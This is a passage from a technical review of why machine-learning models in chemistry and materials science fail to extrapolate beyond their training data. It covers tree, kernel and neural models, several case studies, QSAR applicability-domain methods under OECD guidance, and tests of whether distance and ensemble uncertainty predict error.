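Every threshold in a decision tree lies between two feature values that occur in the training data. Once a molecule's value for a feature exceeds the largest threshold for that feature, increasing it further doesn't change the outcome of any test, so the molecule stays in the same leaf and the tree predicts the same number.

If a tree predicts molecular weight from carbon count and its last group contains the training chains of 13, 14 and 15 carbons, it predicts their average weight, 198 daltons, for every longer chain. The 30-carbon chain weighs 423 daltons. Replacing its carbon count of 30 with the training maximum of 15 would not change the prediction.

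A random forest averages such trees, so it too is constant beyond the last threshold. Gradient boosting adds up trees that it fits one after another, each to the errors that remain. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (2026) gives the usual formula,

ŷ(x) = ŷ₀ + η[T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_M(x)],

where ŷ₀ is the mean of the training target, each T is a tree and η is a small factor that scales its contribution. A sum of step functions is another step function, so boosted trees also end in a flat stretch.

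A random forest can never predict a value above the training maximum, because its predictions are averages of training values. Boosted trees also have an upper limit, and the training maximum is a good approximation to it, but the true limit can be somewhat higher. For example, if feature A alone adds 1 to a baseline of 0 in the training data, and feature B alone also adds 1, boosted trees with one split each can predict 2 for a molecule with both features, although the largest training value was 1.

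### Gaussian processes and other kernel methods

A kernel method predicts from the similarity between the new input and each training input. The similarity is a function k(x, x′), called the kernel. In a Gaussian process the prediction is

ŷ(x) = m + α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ),

where m is the prior mean (usually the average of the training values) and training fixes the weights α. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between the two inputs. The most common choice is k = s²·exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ is a length scale.

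Far from all the training inputs, every k in the sum is close to 0 and the weights are fixed, so the prediction returns to the mean, m. With a single noise-free training molecule, the prediction keeps 61% of that molecule's deviation from m at a distance of one length scale, 14% at two and 1% at three. The predicted variance rises back to its prior level over the same distances.

This behaviour comes from the kernel, so other kernel methods can extrapolate differently. A Gaussian process with a linear kernel behaves like linear regression, and its predictions can grow without limit. The infinitely wide networks in the theorems above are also kernel methods, as Ziomek and colleagues explain. Their average prediction has the form of the sum above with m = 0, but the kernel of a plain ReLU network grows with the size of the input instead of decaying. Layer normalisation works by bounding that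 kernel.

In the example with the slope of 0.3 per unit of z, the property has a training mean of 0 and rises at that rate up to the edge of the data at z = 2. The table compares each model's prediction at z = 24.8 with two possible true values, 0.6 if the property stays constant beyond the edge and 7.4 if it keeps rising.

| Model | Far from the data | Prediction at z = 24.8 | Error if the truth levels off | Error if the truth keeps rising |
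|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | runs away | 7.4 | 6.8 | 0 |
| ReLU or GELU network | runs away | about 7.4 | about 6.8 | about 0 |
| Tree, random forest, boosted trees | stays flat | about 0.6 | about 0 | about 6.8 |
| Gaussian process, stationary kernel | returns to the mean | 0 | 0.6 | 7.4 |

No model is best in both columns, and the training data are not enough to determine which column applies. In practice, the errors are not quite symmetrical, because a flat prediction can be no further from the truth than the truth is from the training values. A prediction that keeps rising or falling can be wrong by any amount, even for a property with a natural limit.

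### The molecular-weight experiment

In *Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?* (April 2025), Walters described a simple test of these ideas. He took 750 random molecules lighter than 400 daltons from ChEMBL, a large public database of bioactive compounds, and trained three models to predict molecular weight. The first was linear regression on count fingerprints, which record how often each substructure occurs. The second was LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on the same fingerprints, and the third was Chemprop.

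LightGBM, Chemprop and linear regression all did reasonably well on 250 further molecules under 400 daltons, with correlations above 0.70 between true and predicted weights. On 250 molecules between 500 and 800 daltons, almost all the LightGBM and Chemprop predictions were below 400 and had no correlation with the true weights. Linear regression predicted higher weights for the heavier molecules and extrapolated well.

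The task suits linear regression very well. A molecule's weight is the sum of its atoms' weights, and the substructure counts rise with the number of atoms, so weight is close to linear in the features. LightGBM's failure also follows from the algebra. Walters's linear regression is a counterexample to his general conclusion that a model can only predict values within its training range.

Chemprop's result is harder to explain. Chemprop ends in an ordinary feedforward network, so by Xu and colleagues' theorem its predictions should extrapolate linearly, which is correct for molecular weight.

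Zhou and Cheng, in *GNN's can extrapolate for some properties, but there's a trick*, found the likely reason, which is that Walters had set Chemprop to average its atom vectors into one vector for the molecule. The average hardly changes when a molecule grows by adding more atoms of the same kinds, so the feedforward network received much the same input for a molecule of 700 daltons as for one of 350. The inputs for large molecules therefore stayed within the range of the training data, and the network had no trend with size to continue. Zhou and Cheng first reproduced the flat result. When they changed only this setting, so that Chemprop added the atom vectors and divided by a constant, it extrapolated well.

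This closely fits the theorem, which predicts a straight line along any ray from the origin. When the program adds up atom vectors, doubling a molecule while keeping its composition roughly doubles its vector, which moves it along such a ray. The drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues describe could also have produced a flat result, but it would not explain why changing the aggregation removed the flatness.

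Whether adding or averaging the atom vectors extrapolates better depends on the property. *Chemprop: Aggregation and Extrapolation* (2025), a blog post that repeats the experiment, compares four ways of combining the vectors on seven computed properties. The two that add the vectors extrapolated well for properties that grow with molecular size, such as weight and surface area, but badly for properties that do not, such as the average weight per atom. Averaging and a weighted version of it showed the opposite pattern. The evidence is limited to scatter plots from models with default settings, and a stricter analysis is needed, according to the post. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it agrees with Heid (2023), who found that for properties that scale with size, it is crucial to combine atoms in a way that also scales with size.

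Descriptor models involve a similar choice between summed and averaged descriptors. A model that relies on averaged descriptors may appear stable on large molecules only because averaging removes information about their size.

### Targets above the training range

The molecular-weight test involved one property and three models. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of the same kind on data without noise. They turned mathematics problems into tables in which a program computes each row's answer from its inputs. In the main test, for each of 100 tables, they took 128 rows, trained on the 102 with the lowest answers and tested on the 26 with the highest. About 96% of the test answers exceeded every training answer, but in 82% of the test rows every basic input was within its training range. The test therefore mainly involves extrapolation in the output.

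The four tree ensembles had median R² values between −3.4 and −5.2. This is worse than always predicting the largest target value in the training set, which would have scored −1.7, presumably because the trees average the highest training values with lower ones. Plain linear regression scored −0.8. Regression with squares and products of the inputs reached 0.94, as many of the underlying rules involve multiplication. Predictions that keep growing outside the training range are therefore an advantage if the model has the right form, and here the models that did were among the simplest.

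The neural methods varied widely. Two networks trained separately on each table scored −1.2 and −4.4, which shows that a model able to predict values outside the training range may still predict them badly. TabPFN, a network that its developers trained in advance on many synthetic tables, predicts for a new table without further training. Version 2 scored −1.3. *From Tables to Time* (2025) attributes that version's tendency to stay near the observed values to the way the developers split each synthetic table at random, so that the network rarely had to predict anything beyond the range it had been shown. Version 2.5 scored 0.76. A network's behaviour outside the data can thus depend on how it was trained as well as on its architecture.

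### The telecom study

The results in *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) do not support blaming the flatness of trees, which is so well known that it can become a convenient explanation for any failure. The models use 123 features of a mobile-network cell to predict suitable settings for its alarms. They trained on seven days of data and made predictions for the next three, which included the most stressful day in the data set. On the test days, one feature, a total of inactive time, reached 15.3, against a training maximum of 7.5.

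XGBoost had an R² of −12.46 in predicting the length of the monitoring window in hours, and −113.44 in predicting the tolerated inactive time in minutes. Three neural networks scored between 0.59 and 0.96 on the first setting and between 0.70 and 0.85 on the second. According to the paper, XGBoost failed because it had to extrapolate. The extreme inputs fell outside all of the trees' final groups, or leaves, so the model returned the value of the nearest leaf and produced "severely inflated" settings.

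But every input falls in some leaf, because the outermost leaves extend to infinity. The value in an outermost leaf is an ordinary one from the edge of the training data. If more inactivity calls for a higher setting, as the paper's rule for deriving the settings implies, a flat prediction on an extreme day should be too low. According to the paper, the test features had already been confined to the training range. This doesn't change a tree's predictions, so it could not have caused or prevented the failure.

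The error figures for inactive time are the strongest evidence against the explanation that one extreme day caused the failure. The mean absolute error was 143.3 minutes and the RMSE was 144.0. They can be this close only if nearly all the errors are about the same size, and here the implied standard deviation is just 13 minutes around 143. If the model had failed on a single day that made up a third of the test rows and been accurate on the rest, the RMSE would have been about 1.7 times the mean absolute error. XGBoost was wrong by well over an hour on almost every row, including those from ordinary days, so one extreme day cannot be the main cause. A mismatch in scaling or a fit that never converged could produce such errors, but the published figures do not show which it was.

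Extrapolation remains possible for the length of the monitoring window. The RMSE for that length was 2.5 hours and the mean absolute error was 1.2 hours, a gap consistent with a model that was badly wrong on a minority of rows.

### The ship-emissions study

In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) checked the same explanation directly. They predicted ships' annual fuel consumption from tracking data and ship characteristics, using 2,443 yearly records for dry bulk carriers, which transport loose cargo such as grain or ore. The power the main engine needs rises with the cube of the ship's speed, which provides a physical benchmark.

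When trained on data from 2019 and 2020 and tested on 2021, every fitted model came within a few percent of the fleet's total consumption. When the smallest or largest quarter of the ships was left out of training, the tree-based models tended to predict too much for the smallest ships and too little for the largest, as expected from models that repeat the value at the edge of the training data. The errors were larger still when the models were trained on container ships and tested on bulk carriers, or the reverse. Trees again predicted too much for the bulk carriers, which are slower, and too little for the container ships. Linear models without built-in physics were also unreliable, underpredicting in both directions.

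The last test changed every ship's speed by between −20% and +10% and kept the distance the same. By the physical formula, slower ships should burn markedly less fuel, but the pure machine-learning models predicted almost no change.

Kasahara and colleagues found that the flat ends of the trees explain only a small part of this. They replaced the reported fuel consumption with values calculated from the physical formula, which removes all noise, and retrained the models. If flat ends were the main problem, the response to speed should have stayed flat. But random forests and CatBoost, another boosting program, came fairly close to the benchmark, and only standard gradient boosting clearly departed from it, towards the ends of the range.

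The inputs had not moved far either. Kasahara and colleagues measured each ship's Mahalanobis distance after the change in speed and counted how many ships lay beyond the 95th percentile of the original data. The share would be 5% with no change, and it was between 5% and 10% for the features of the machine-learning models. A regression without trees, which kept the physical formula but estimated its coefficients freely, also lost much of the response to speed. Measurement errors did not account for the result, and Kasahara and colleagues leave the main cause open.

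A model can therefore respond too weakly to a feature within the range of its training data, even when its predicted totals are accurate. In the study's cost-benefit calculation for bulk carriers, slower sailing pays off if the model's response to speed matches the physics, but loses money if the response is flat.

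## The applicability domain and detection from the inputs alone

Training data cannot show whether a trend continues beyond them, so users of a model need a way to tell which new molecules lie outside the data. QSAR researchers call the region where they consider a model's predictions reliable its applicability domain. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a guide for regulators from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes it as the chemical structures and property values for which a model has a given reliability. Most methods for drawing the boundary compare a new molecule's feature vector with the training vectors and use neither the measured property nor the model's predictions. They therefore need little computation and work with any kind of model, but they measure how unfamiliar a molecule is, which is only a proxy for the model's error on it.

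### The OECD principles and current regulation

The applicability domain has been a formal part of chemical regulation since November 2004, when OECD member countries agreed on five principles for validating QSAR models. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of fit, robustness and predictive power and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, came into force in 2007 and lets companies use QSAR predictions where test data are missing, if they can justify the model.

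According to an explanatory note to the principles, a domain is required because QSAR models are simplifications, so each one is reliable only for certain types of structure, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The principle does not specify a method for finding these limits, and the note only recommends further work on the question.

The 2023 framework still prescribes no method, because several are valid. It also sets no thresholds, because scientists have not agreed on any and a suitable limit depends on the property and the decision. It mainly adds principles for individual predictions, because even a valid model can give an unacceptable prediction for a particular substance. These principles require that the input is correct, the substance is within the applicability domain, the prediction is reliable, and the result suits the regulatory purpose.

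If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should normally disregard the prediction, though the framework allows exceptions, such as when the experiment is technically impossible but the regulator still needs a number. Near the boundary, the decision depends on a separate assessment of reliability, which includes the model's accuracy on similar substances with known values. Such evidence can even support a prediction outside the domain. For example, the domain may exclude a class of chemicals only because no measurements existed when the developers built the model. If new measurements on that class agree with the model, its predictions for that class become more credible. Conversely, a prediction is less reliable if few training substances lie near the new one, even when every descriptor is within range.

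The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a standard form for reporting results that combine several predictions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) regards the framework as a written version of its practice from ten years of evaluating QSAR results under REACH.

Many published models do not meet the basic requirement of defining an applicability domain. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models published between 2010 and 2024 that predict how chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system. For 32 of them, about 37%, the developers had defined no domain. This matters less for four of the 32, which cover only polychlorinated biphenyls or their hydroxylated forms, because that family is so narrow that it almost defines its own domain. Developers who did define a domain most often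 used leverage.

### Range checks

A range check flags any molecule outside the training box, which means any molecule that does not satisfy

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ

for every feature j. It catches the 30-carbon chain, as long as the check comes before any winsorising, but it misses gaps and unusual combinations inside the box.

*New public QSAR model for carcinogenicity* (Fjodorova, Vračko and colleagues, 2010) gives such ranges for a model that sorts chemicals into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. The model came out of CAESAR, an EU project that developed QSAR models for REACH. In one version, which has twelve descriptors, the phosphate count runs from 0 to 2, so a chemical with three phosphate groups is outside the domain. Another descriptor, a ring index called D/Dr06, runs from 0 to 1,114.64, but the range doesn't show whether a hundred training chemicals have values near the top or only one.

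Fjodorova and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and that the ranges don't account for the property. The CAESAR software therefore also retrieves the six most similar training chemicals and reports the model's error on each, so that a user can see whether the model has done well in that part of chemical space.

A single extreme training molecule can make a feature's range almost useless as a test of whether a model applies. He, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Enables Accurate and Rapid Prediction of Active Molecules*, built models of activity against breast cancer cells and suggested molecular weight as a simple test of whether a molecule suits them. The weights in their data run from 108.10 to 5,714.45, so even the giant toxin maitotoxin, at 3,422, would pass. Replacing the extremes with the 1st and 99th percentiles would narrow the range, but 2% of ordinary molecules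 would then fail on each feature. With fastprop's 1,613 descriptors, a molecule would fail on an average of 32.

Principal component analysis (PCA) lets a range check catch unusual combinations. It rotates the axes so that the first lies along the direction in which the training molecules vary most, and each later axis along the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones. A molecule's score on component k is

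tₖ = vₖᵀz,

where z is its standardised feature vector and vₖ is the unit vector along the component. The range check then uses the scores in place of the original features.

In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.95, a range check on the features passes the molecule at (2, −2), because each value is ordinary on its own. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the two features, each divided by √2, and their variances are 1.95 and 0.05. The molecule's score on the difference is 4/√2 = 2.83, which is 12.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the principal-component box excludes it.

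However, analysts usually keep only the components with the largest variances. If they kept only the sum in this example, the molecule would have a score of 0 and look average. Methods based on reconstruction error measure what this step discards. Rotating the axes also doesn't help detect molecules that fall in gaps within a component's range.

### Distance from the centre: Mahalanobis distance and leverage

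The Mahalanobis distance D (D² = zᵀR⁻¹z), which also appears in the variance formula for linear regression, accounts for correlations without discarding any components. D² is 8/0.05 = 160 for the molecule at (2, −2) and 8/1.95 = 4.1 for one at (2, 2). If the features have a joint normal distribution, 99% of ordinary molecules have a D² below 9.2. A cutoff at that value therefore flags only the first molecule, which has an unusual combination of values, although the individual values are equally far from their means in both.

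Leverage is nearly the same quantity on a different scale. For a new molecule with feature vector x, it is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x,

where X has one row for each training molecule, and both x and the rows of X contain an extra 1 for the model's intercept. With n training molecules and features standardised by the population formula, this simplifies to

h = (1 + D²)/n.

The leverages of the n training molecules add up to p + 1, where p is the number of features, so their average is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning limit is three times this average, 3(p + 1)/n.

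With one standardised feature and 20 training molecules, the limit is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3. A new molecule at z = 6 has a leverage of

(1 + 36)/20 = 1.85,

about six times the limit. Since no training molecule can have a leverage above 1, the value 1.85 would be proof of an input outside the training range even without the limit. A molecule exceeds the limit of 0.3 once its z is beyond ±2.24.

Both measures fail when the training data have a gap near the middle. In a one-feature version of the earlier example of fragments and drugs, ten fragments weigh 100, 110, …, 190 daltons and twenty drugs weigh 410, 420, …, 600. The mean is 385 and the standard deviation is 177, so a new molecule of 300 daltons has a z of only −0.48. Its leverage is 0.04, against a limit of 0.2. Only six of the thirty training molecules have a lower leverage, although no training molecule is within 100 daltons of the new one.

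The warning limit also becomes more lenient as the number of features grows. Setting (1 + D²)/n equal to 3(p + 1)/n gives

D² = 3p + 2.

The number of training molecules cancels out. With one normally distributed feature, the rule flags 2.5% of ordinary molecules. With 25 such features, D² has to exceed 77, and the rule flags fewer than one in a million. If those features are uncorrelated, a molecule that is ordinary on 24 of them and unusual on one typically needs a z-score beyond 7.3 on that feature to be flagged.

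*Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 25-descriptor model from the US health agency that assesses hazardous substances. The model predicts how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormones in the blood. It was trained on 1,001 compounds, so the limit was 3 × 26/1,001, or about 0.08. Of the 199 compounds in the test set, 97.5% were within the limit, as were 96.0% of the 299 in the validation set. Normally distributed descriptors would put far fewer compounds outside it, which suggests that real descriptors have many more extreme values.

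Hou and colleagues warn against taking these percentages as evidence that the model generalises. All the compounds came from the same chemical inventory, so the sets were bound to resemble one another. Predictions for compounds inside the domain can also be inaccurate. Their best single model, which used boosted trees, had an R² of 0.58 on the test set. Its mean absolute error was 14.6 percentage points for compounds with a measured activity below about 30%, and 26.2 points for those above about 70%. Leverage cannot be used to detect this difference because it is calculated without the measured activity.

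In linear regression, leverage also determines the variance of a prediction, but for boosted trees it is just a distance from the training mean.

### Distance from the neighbours

The gap at 300 daltons is easy to find by comparing the new molecule with its nearest training molecules instead of the mean. The k-nearest-neighbour method calculates

d̄ = [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, xₖ)]/k,

where x₁ to xₖ are the k closest training molecules and d is usually the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between standardised feature vectors. With k = 5 and mass as the only feature, the 300-dalton molecule has an average distance of 118 daltons. No training molecule has an average above 30.

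This method applies one cut-off to the whole training set, which works poorly when some regions are much denser than others. Suppose the ten fragments weighed 181, 182, …, 190 daltons, while the drugs were still 10 daltons apart. A new molecule of 205 daltons would have an average distance of 17 daltons. That is normal for a drug, so the method accepts the molecule, even though it is much farther from the fragments than they are from each other.

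The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing a molecule's local density with that of its neighbours. The calculation starts from a reachability distance between molecules a and b,

r(a, b) = max[dₖ(b), d(a, b)],

where dₖ(b) is the distance from b to its own k-th neighbour. The local density ρ(a) is 1 divided by the average of r(a, b) over the k nearest neighbours of a. Then

LOF(a) = (average ρ of the k neighbours) / ρ(a).

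A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 means the molecule is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means it is more isolated. The 205-dalton molecule has an LOF of about 5.

LOF does not detect sparsity when the whole region is sparse. If the drugs were 100 daltons apart, a new molecule halfway between two of them would be 50 daltons from the closest training molecule, but its LOF would still be near 1 because its neighbours are just as isolated.

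He and colleagues used LOF to define the domains of their breast cancer models. They first reduced 1,024-bit fingerprints to two principal components, and LOF then found few outliers. This is weak reassurance, because a molecule can be typical on two components and still differ from every training molecule in ways those components don't capture.

Kernel density estimation approximates the probability density p(x) directly. It places a small bell-shaped hump on every training molecule and adds up the humps. With Gaussian humps of width s, the estimate is proportional to

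exp(−d₁²/2s²) + exp(−d₂²/2s²) + … + exp(−dₙ²/2s²),

where dᵢ is the distance to training molecule i. The method can follow gaps, separate clusters and curved shapes, but the result depends heavily on s. In the original mass example, with s = 20 daltons, the density at 300 is about five million times lower than at the most isolated training molecule. With s = 150, the humps fill the gap, and the density at 300 is higher than at the lightest fragment.

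### Fingerprint similarity

Chemists often measure similarity with substructures instead of descriptors. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is

T = c/(a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of different substructures in each molecule's fingerprint and c is the number they share. If one molecule has 40 substructures, the other has 50 and they share 30, T is 30/60 = 0.5. Identical fingerprints give 1. A detector finds the highest similarity between the new molecule and any training molecule, and flags the new one if that similarity is below a chosen limit.

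Fingerprint similarity to the training set can detect a molecule that contains an element absent from that set. If the element is boron, for example, fastprop's standardised boron count is always 0, so it adds nothing to a descriptor distance. A boron compound's fingerprint, however, includes substructures that no training molecule has. These substructures reduce the similarity noticeably for a small molecule but much less for a large one.

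The similarity check makes the opposite error with long chains. Common fingerprints record which patterns occur within two bonds of each atom, but not how often. A 30-carbon chain contains the same patterns as a 15-carbon chain, so their fingerprints are identical and T is 1. The check therefore accepts the longer chain despite its extreme Wiener index.

The OECD framework also gives a chemical reason not to rely on similarity scores alone. A fragment can be decisive for one property and irrelevant to another, and sometimes a property depends on a combination of fragments. But a standard fingerprint weights all patterns equally, whatever the property.

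### Choosing a threshold

Every distance or density measure needs a cut-off. A common way to set it is to calculate the same measure for each training molecule, without counting the molecule as its own neighbour, and take the 95th percentile. By design, about 5% of ordinary new molecules will then exceed the cut-off, or about 5,000 in a library of 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the expense of testing them, or the loss from discarding them, compares with the harm from a bad prediction.

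The choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of distance. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, tried several cut-offs on two CAESAR models that predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Each model has five descriptors and 378 training chemicals. For one model, they measured the Euclidean distance from the training mean to each of 108 chemicals from a separate source.

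| Cut-off for distance from the training mean | Chemicals flagged, of 108 |
|---|---|
| Three times the average training distance | 1 |
| Largest training distance | 4 |
| 95th percentile of training distances | 12 |
| Twice the average training distance | 12 |
| Average plus half a standard deviation | 36 |

No cut-off was best for every distance measure. Sahigara and colleagues chose the 95th percentile because it flagged a reasonable number of chemicals and tended to improve accuracy on the rest.

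### The 2012 comparison

Sahigara and colleagues compared the classical detectors on the same two models, using that cut-off for the distance methods. They used the 108 outside chemicals and 95 test chemicals that CAESAR had drawn at random from the same data as the training set. The table gives some of the results for the first model. The last column is Q² for the outside chemicals that each method left in the domain. Q² is a version of R² that measures errors against the variance of the training set.

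| Method | Flagged, of 95 similar chemicals | Flagged, of 108 outside chemicals | Q² on the remaining outside chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Range check | 0 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Principal-component box | 2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 8 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 | 0.72 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 46 | 0.77 |

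The nearest-neighbour method gives the best compromise here, because it achieves almost the same accuracy as kernel density while rejecting 13 chemicals instead of 46. The Mahalanobis distance flags five chemicals and barely changes the accuracy. On the second model it does slightly worse than no filter, with a Q² of 0.62 on the remaining external chemicals against 0.63 for the full set.

These differences depend on very few chemicals. The two that the range check flagged account for about 18% of the total squared error on the outside set. Sahigara and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to three chemicals whose accumulation the model had badly underestimated, so a method that flagged those three looks good regardless of how it handled the other 105.

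The kernel-density result is also suspicious because the method rejected 29 of the 95 chemicals in a random test set, which should resemble the training set. This may be because each training chemical adds a hump to the density estimate at its own position, which raises the estimated density there but not at new chemicals. The effect is large when the humps are narrow, unless the calculation leaves out each chemical's own contribution.

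Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no method suits every case and advised trying all of them before assessing a new set of compounds. The study is a useful direct comparison of the classical methods, but its models had only five descriptors. With so few descriptors and 378 training chemicals, the expected number of descriptors on which an ordinary molecule falls outside the training range is at most 0.03, so the range check flagged almost nothing. The corresponding figure for fastprop's descriptors and 1,000 training molecules was 3.2.

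### Detection with hundreds or thousands of features

Distances become less informative as features are added. For p independent, normally distributed and standardised features, the distance between two random molecules is close to √(2p) on average, but its standard deviation stays near 1 however large p becomes. With 1,613 such features, typical distances are about 57, give or take 1, so the nearest training molecule is almost as far away as the farthest.

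Suppose that one of the 1,613 features has a z of 6 and all the others are ordinary. The typical distance to a training molecule rises only from 56.8 to 57.1, which is well within the normal variation. A range check would flag the value if no training molecule had a z near 6. The boron example, with z = 158, would still stand out by distance because it raises the distance to about 168. Real descriptors are correlated and behave like a smaller number of independent features, so a single extreme value is still harder to detect by distance when there are many descriptors, but the effect is weaker than in this calculation.

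Leverage fails for a different reason when the training set is small relative to the number of features. When p + 1 exceeds a third of the number of training molecules, n, the warning limit 3(p + 1)/n is above 1, the highest leverage a training molecule can have. With 1,613 features, this happens with any training set of fewer than 4,842 molecules. When p + 1 exceeds n, the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used. Strong correlations between descriptors can make the inverse unstable with far fewer features.

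One solution is to select features before calculating leverage. Hou and colleagues, for example, first reduced 5,636 descriptors to 25. Leverage then cannot detect an extreme value on a discarded descriptor, but that value cannot directly affect the prediction because the model does not use the descriptor.

Trinh, Lasala and colleagues (2023), in *On the Development of Descriptor-Based Machine Learning Models for Thermodynamic Properties*, looked for methods that could detect unusual molecules using about 2,500 descriptors. Their models predicted the enthalpy of formation and the entropy of molecules in the gas state. They argue that most classical detection methods suit problems with fewer than ten features, so they compared three alternatives. For each, they removed the 30% of molecules rated most unusual and measured the mean absolute error on the test set.

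An isolation forest reduced the error by a factor of 1.6. It uses only the inputs and calculates no distances. It builds trees that split randomly chosen features at random values until each molecule is alone, and it counts the splits. Unusual molecules tend to be isolated after fewer splits. Dilution still affects the method, because if a molecule is unusual on only one of 2,500 features, the trees will rarely split on that feature.

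The second alternative applied the nearest-neighbour method to a two-dimensional map of the descriptors, made with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar molecules together. It reduced the error by a factor of only 1.1. Reducing the descriptors to two dimensions restores the contrast between distances but may not preserve the differences that matter for the property.

The confidence of a random forest, which depends on a fitted model as well as the inputs, gave the largest improvement, a factor of 2.5. Some of the gain from each method may reflect an easier test set, since removing difficult molecules lowers the average error without improving any individual prediction. But all three methods removed the same share of molecules, so the differences between them suggest that position in descriptor space alone misses much of what makes a molecule hard to predict.

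## Whether distance and model uncertainty predict error

Trinh and colleagues found, using a random forest, that a fitted model can add information about its own errors. Researchers get this information from disagreement within an ensemble, Gaussian-process variance, reconstruction error or conformal prediction intervals. All of these measures can fail far from the training data, often for the same reason the prediction does. A score is useful only if the molecules it flags have larger errors than the rest.

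### Testing a score against error

Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023), in *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, combined three collections of solubilities in water into 20,229 training and 1,641 test molecules. They described each molecule with 721 Mordred descriptors and 87 others. They retrained an ensemble of trees 1,000 times on random parts of the training data, so that each molecule was left out and predicted about 100 times. The 20% of molecules with the largest or most variable errors counted as badly predicted. Separately, they ran 18 standard anomaly detectors on the molecules and flagged any that at least two detectors picked out.

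| | Badly predicted | Well predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unusual | 2,693 | 5,765 |
| Not flagged | 1,353 | 10,418 |

The detectors missed 33% of the badly predicted molecules and flagged 36% of the well-predicted ones. Of the molecules flagged as unusual, 32% were badly predicted, compared with 11% of the others. Flagged molecules were therefore nearly three times as likely to be badly predicted, but the model still predicted most of them well.

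Both error rates depend on the cut-off. ROC-AUC, applied here to bad and good predictions instead of active and inactive molecules, does not.

Another test discards the molecules with the worst scores and measures the error on the rest. Panapitiya and Saldanha set limits on single descriptors, just beyond the bulk of the training values, and ranked the limits by how badly the model had predicted the training molecules beyond them. Applying the first 21 limits removed 10.6% of the test molecules and lowered the RMSE from 1.04 to 0.90 log units. Removing molecules at random did not change the RMSE. The molecules removed by the limits therefore had an RMSE of about 1.8, twice that of the others. Half the improvement came from removing the first 2.9%, so a few extreme molecules accounted for much of the excess error. The removed molecules included some with long carbon chains.

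Such limits would not help with the 1,353 badly predicted molecules that looked ordinary. Panapitiya and Saldanha suggest that measurement errors, or isomers with nearly the same descriptors but different solubilities, could explain the poor predictions.

The third test is to plot error against score and calculate a Spearman correlation, which compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the error always rises with the score and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Even a perfect score would not give a correlation of 1, because a poor model is sometimes right by luck. If errors are normally distributed and one molecule's error has twice the standard deviation of another's, the first molecule has the smaller error 30% of the time.

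### Ensemble disagreement

An ensemble consists of M models that differ in their random starting weights or in the sample of data used to train them. Its prediction is the average ȳ, and its disagreement is the standard deviation s, where

s² = [(ŷ₁ − ȳ)² + (ŷ₂ − ȳ)² + … + (ŷ_M − ȳ)²]/(M − 1).

Near the training data, all the models have to fit similar values. Farther out they are free to disagree, but nothing forces them to.

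Every tree in a random forest gives a constant prediction beyond its last threshold, so the spread of the trees' predictions, s, is constant there too. On a single feature, s is exactly the same at z = 24.8 as just past the last threshold. If the trees happen to end on similar values, s is small at any distance and the forest looks confident. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) addresses this overconfidence by fitting a Gaussian process in each leaf of a single tree. The process takes over as an input's Mahalanobis distance from the leaf's training data grows, so the tree needs a distance check to widen its uncertainty.

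Neural networks tend to disagree more with distance, because each continues along its own slope, but the disagreement can grow too slowly to reflect the error. The earlier property, for example, rises by 0.3 units per standard deviation of the Wiener index up to z = 2 and then levels off. Suppose several networks agree at z = 2 and continue with slopes that average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.05. At z = 24.8, s is 0.05 × 22.8 ≈ 1.1 units, while the average prediction is wrong by 6.8. The disagreement reflects only the differences between the slopes, so it misses the error the networks share by continuing to rise after the property levels off.

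Ensemble disagreement can also understate error in neural networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested ensembles on graphene, graphite and diamond. Under strong compression or tension, the predicted energies drifted away from the true ones, and in many cases the disagreement between the networks grew too slowly to reflect the error.

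How reliable a model's uncertainties are also depends on the type of shift. The ensembles in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) had almost equally reliable uncertainties on familiar and unfamiliar atomic systems, but all of them were strongly overconfident when extrapolating in energy. Reliable uncertainties on new kinds of material are therefore weak evidence that they will be reliable at more extreme values.

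Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less compute by repeating one network's prediction with different units switched off at random. In *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with evidential regression, in which the network also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty, and with a combination of the two. They trained twelve graph networks on 1,375 tasks, each with a different set of unusual materials held back. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error.

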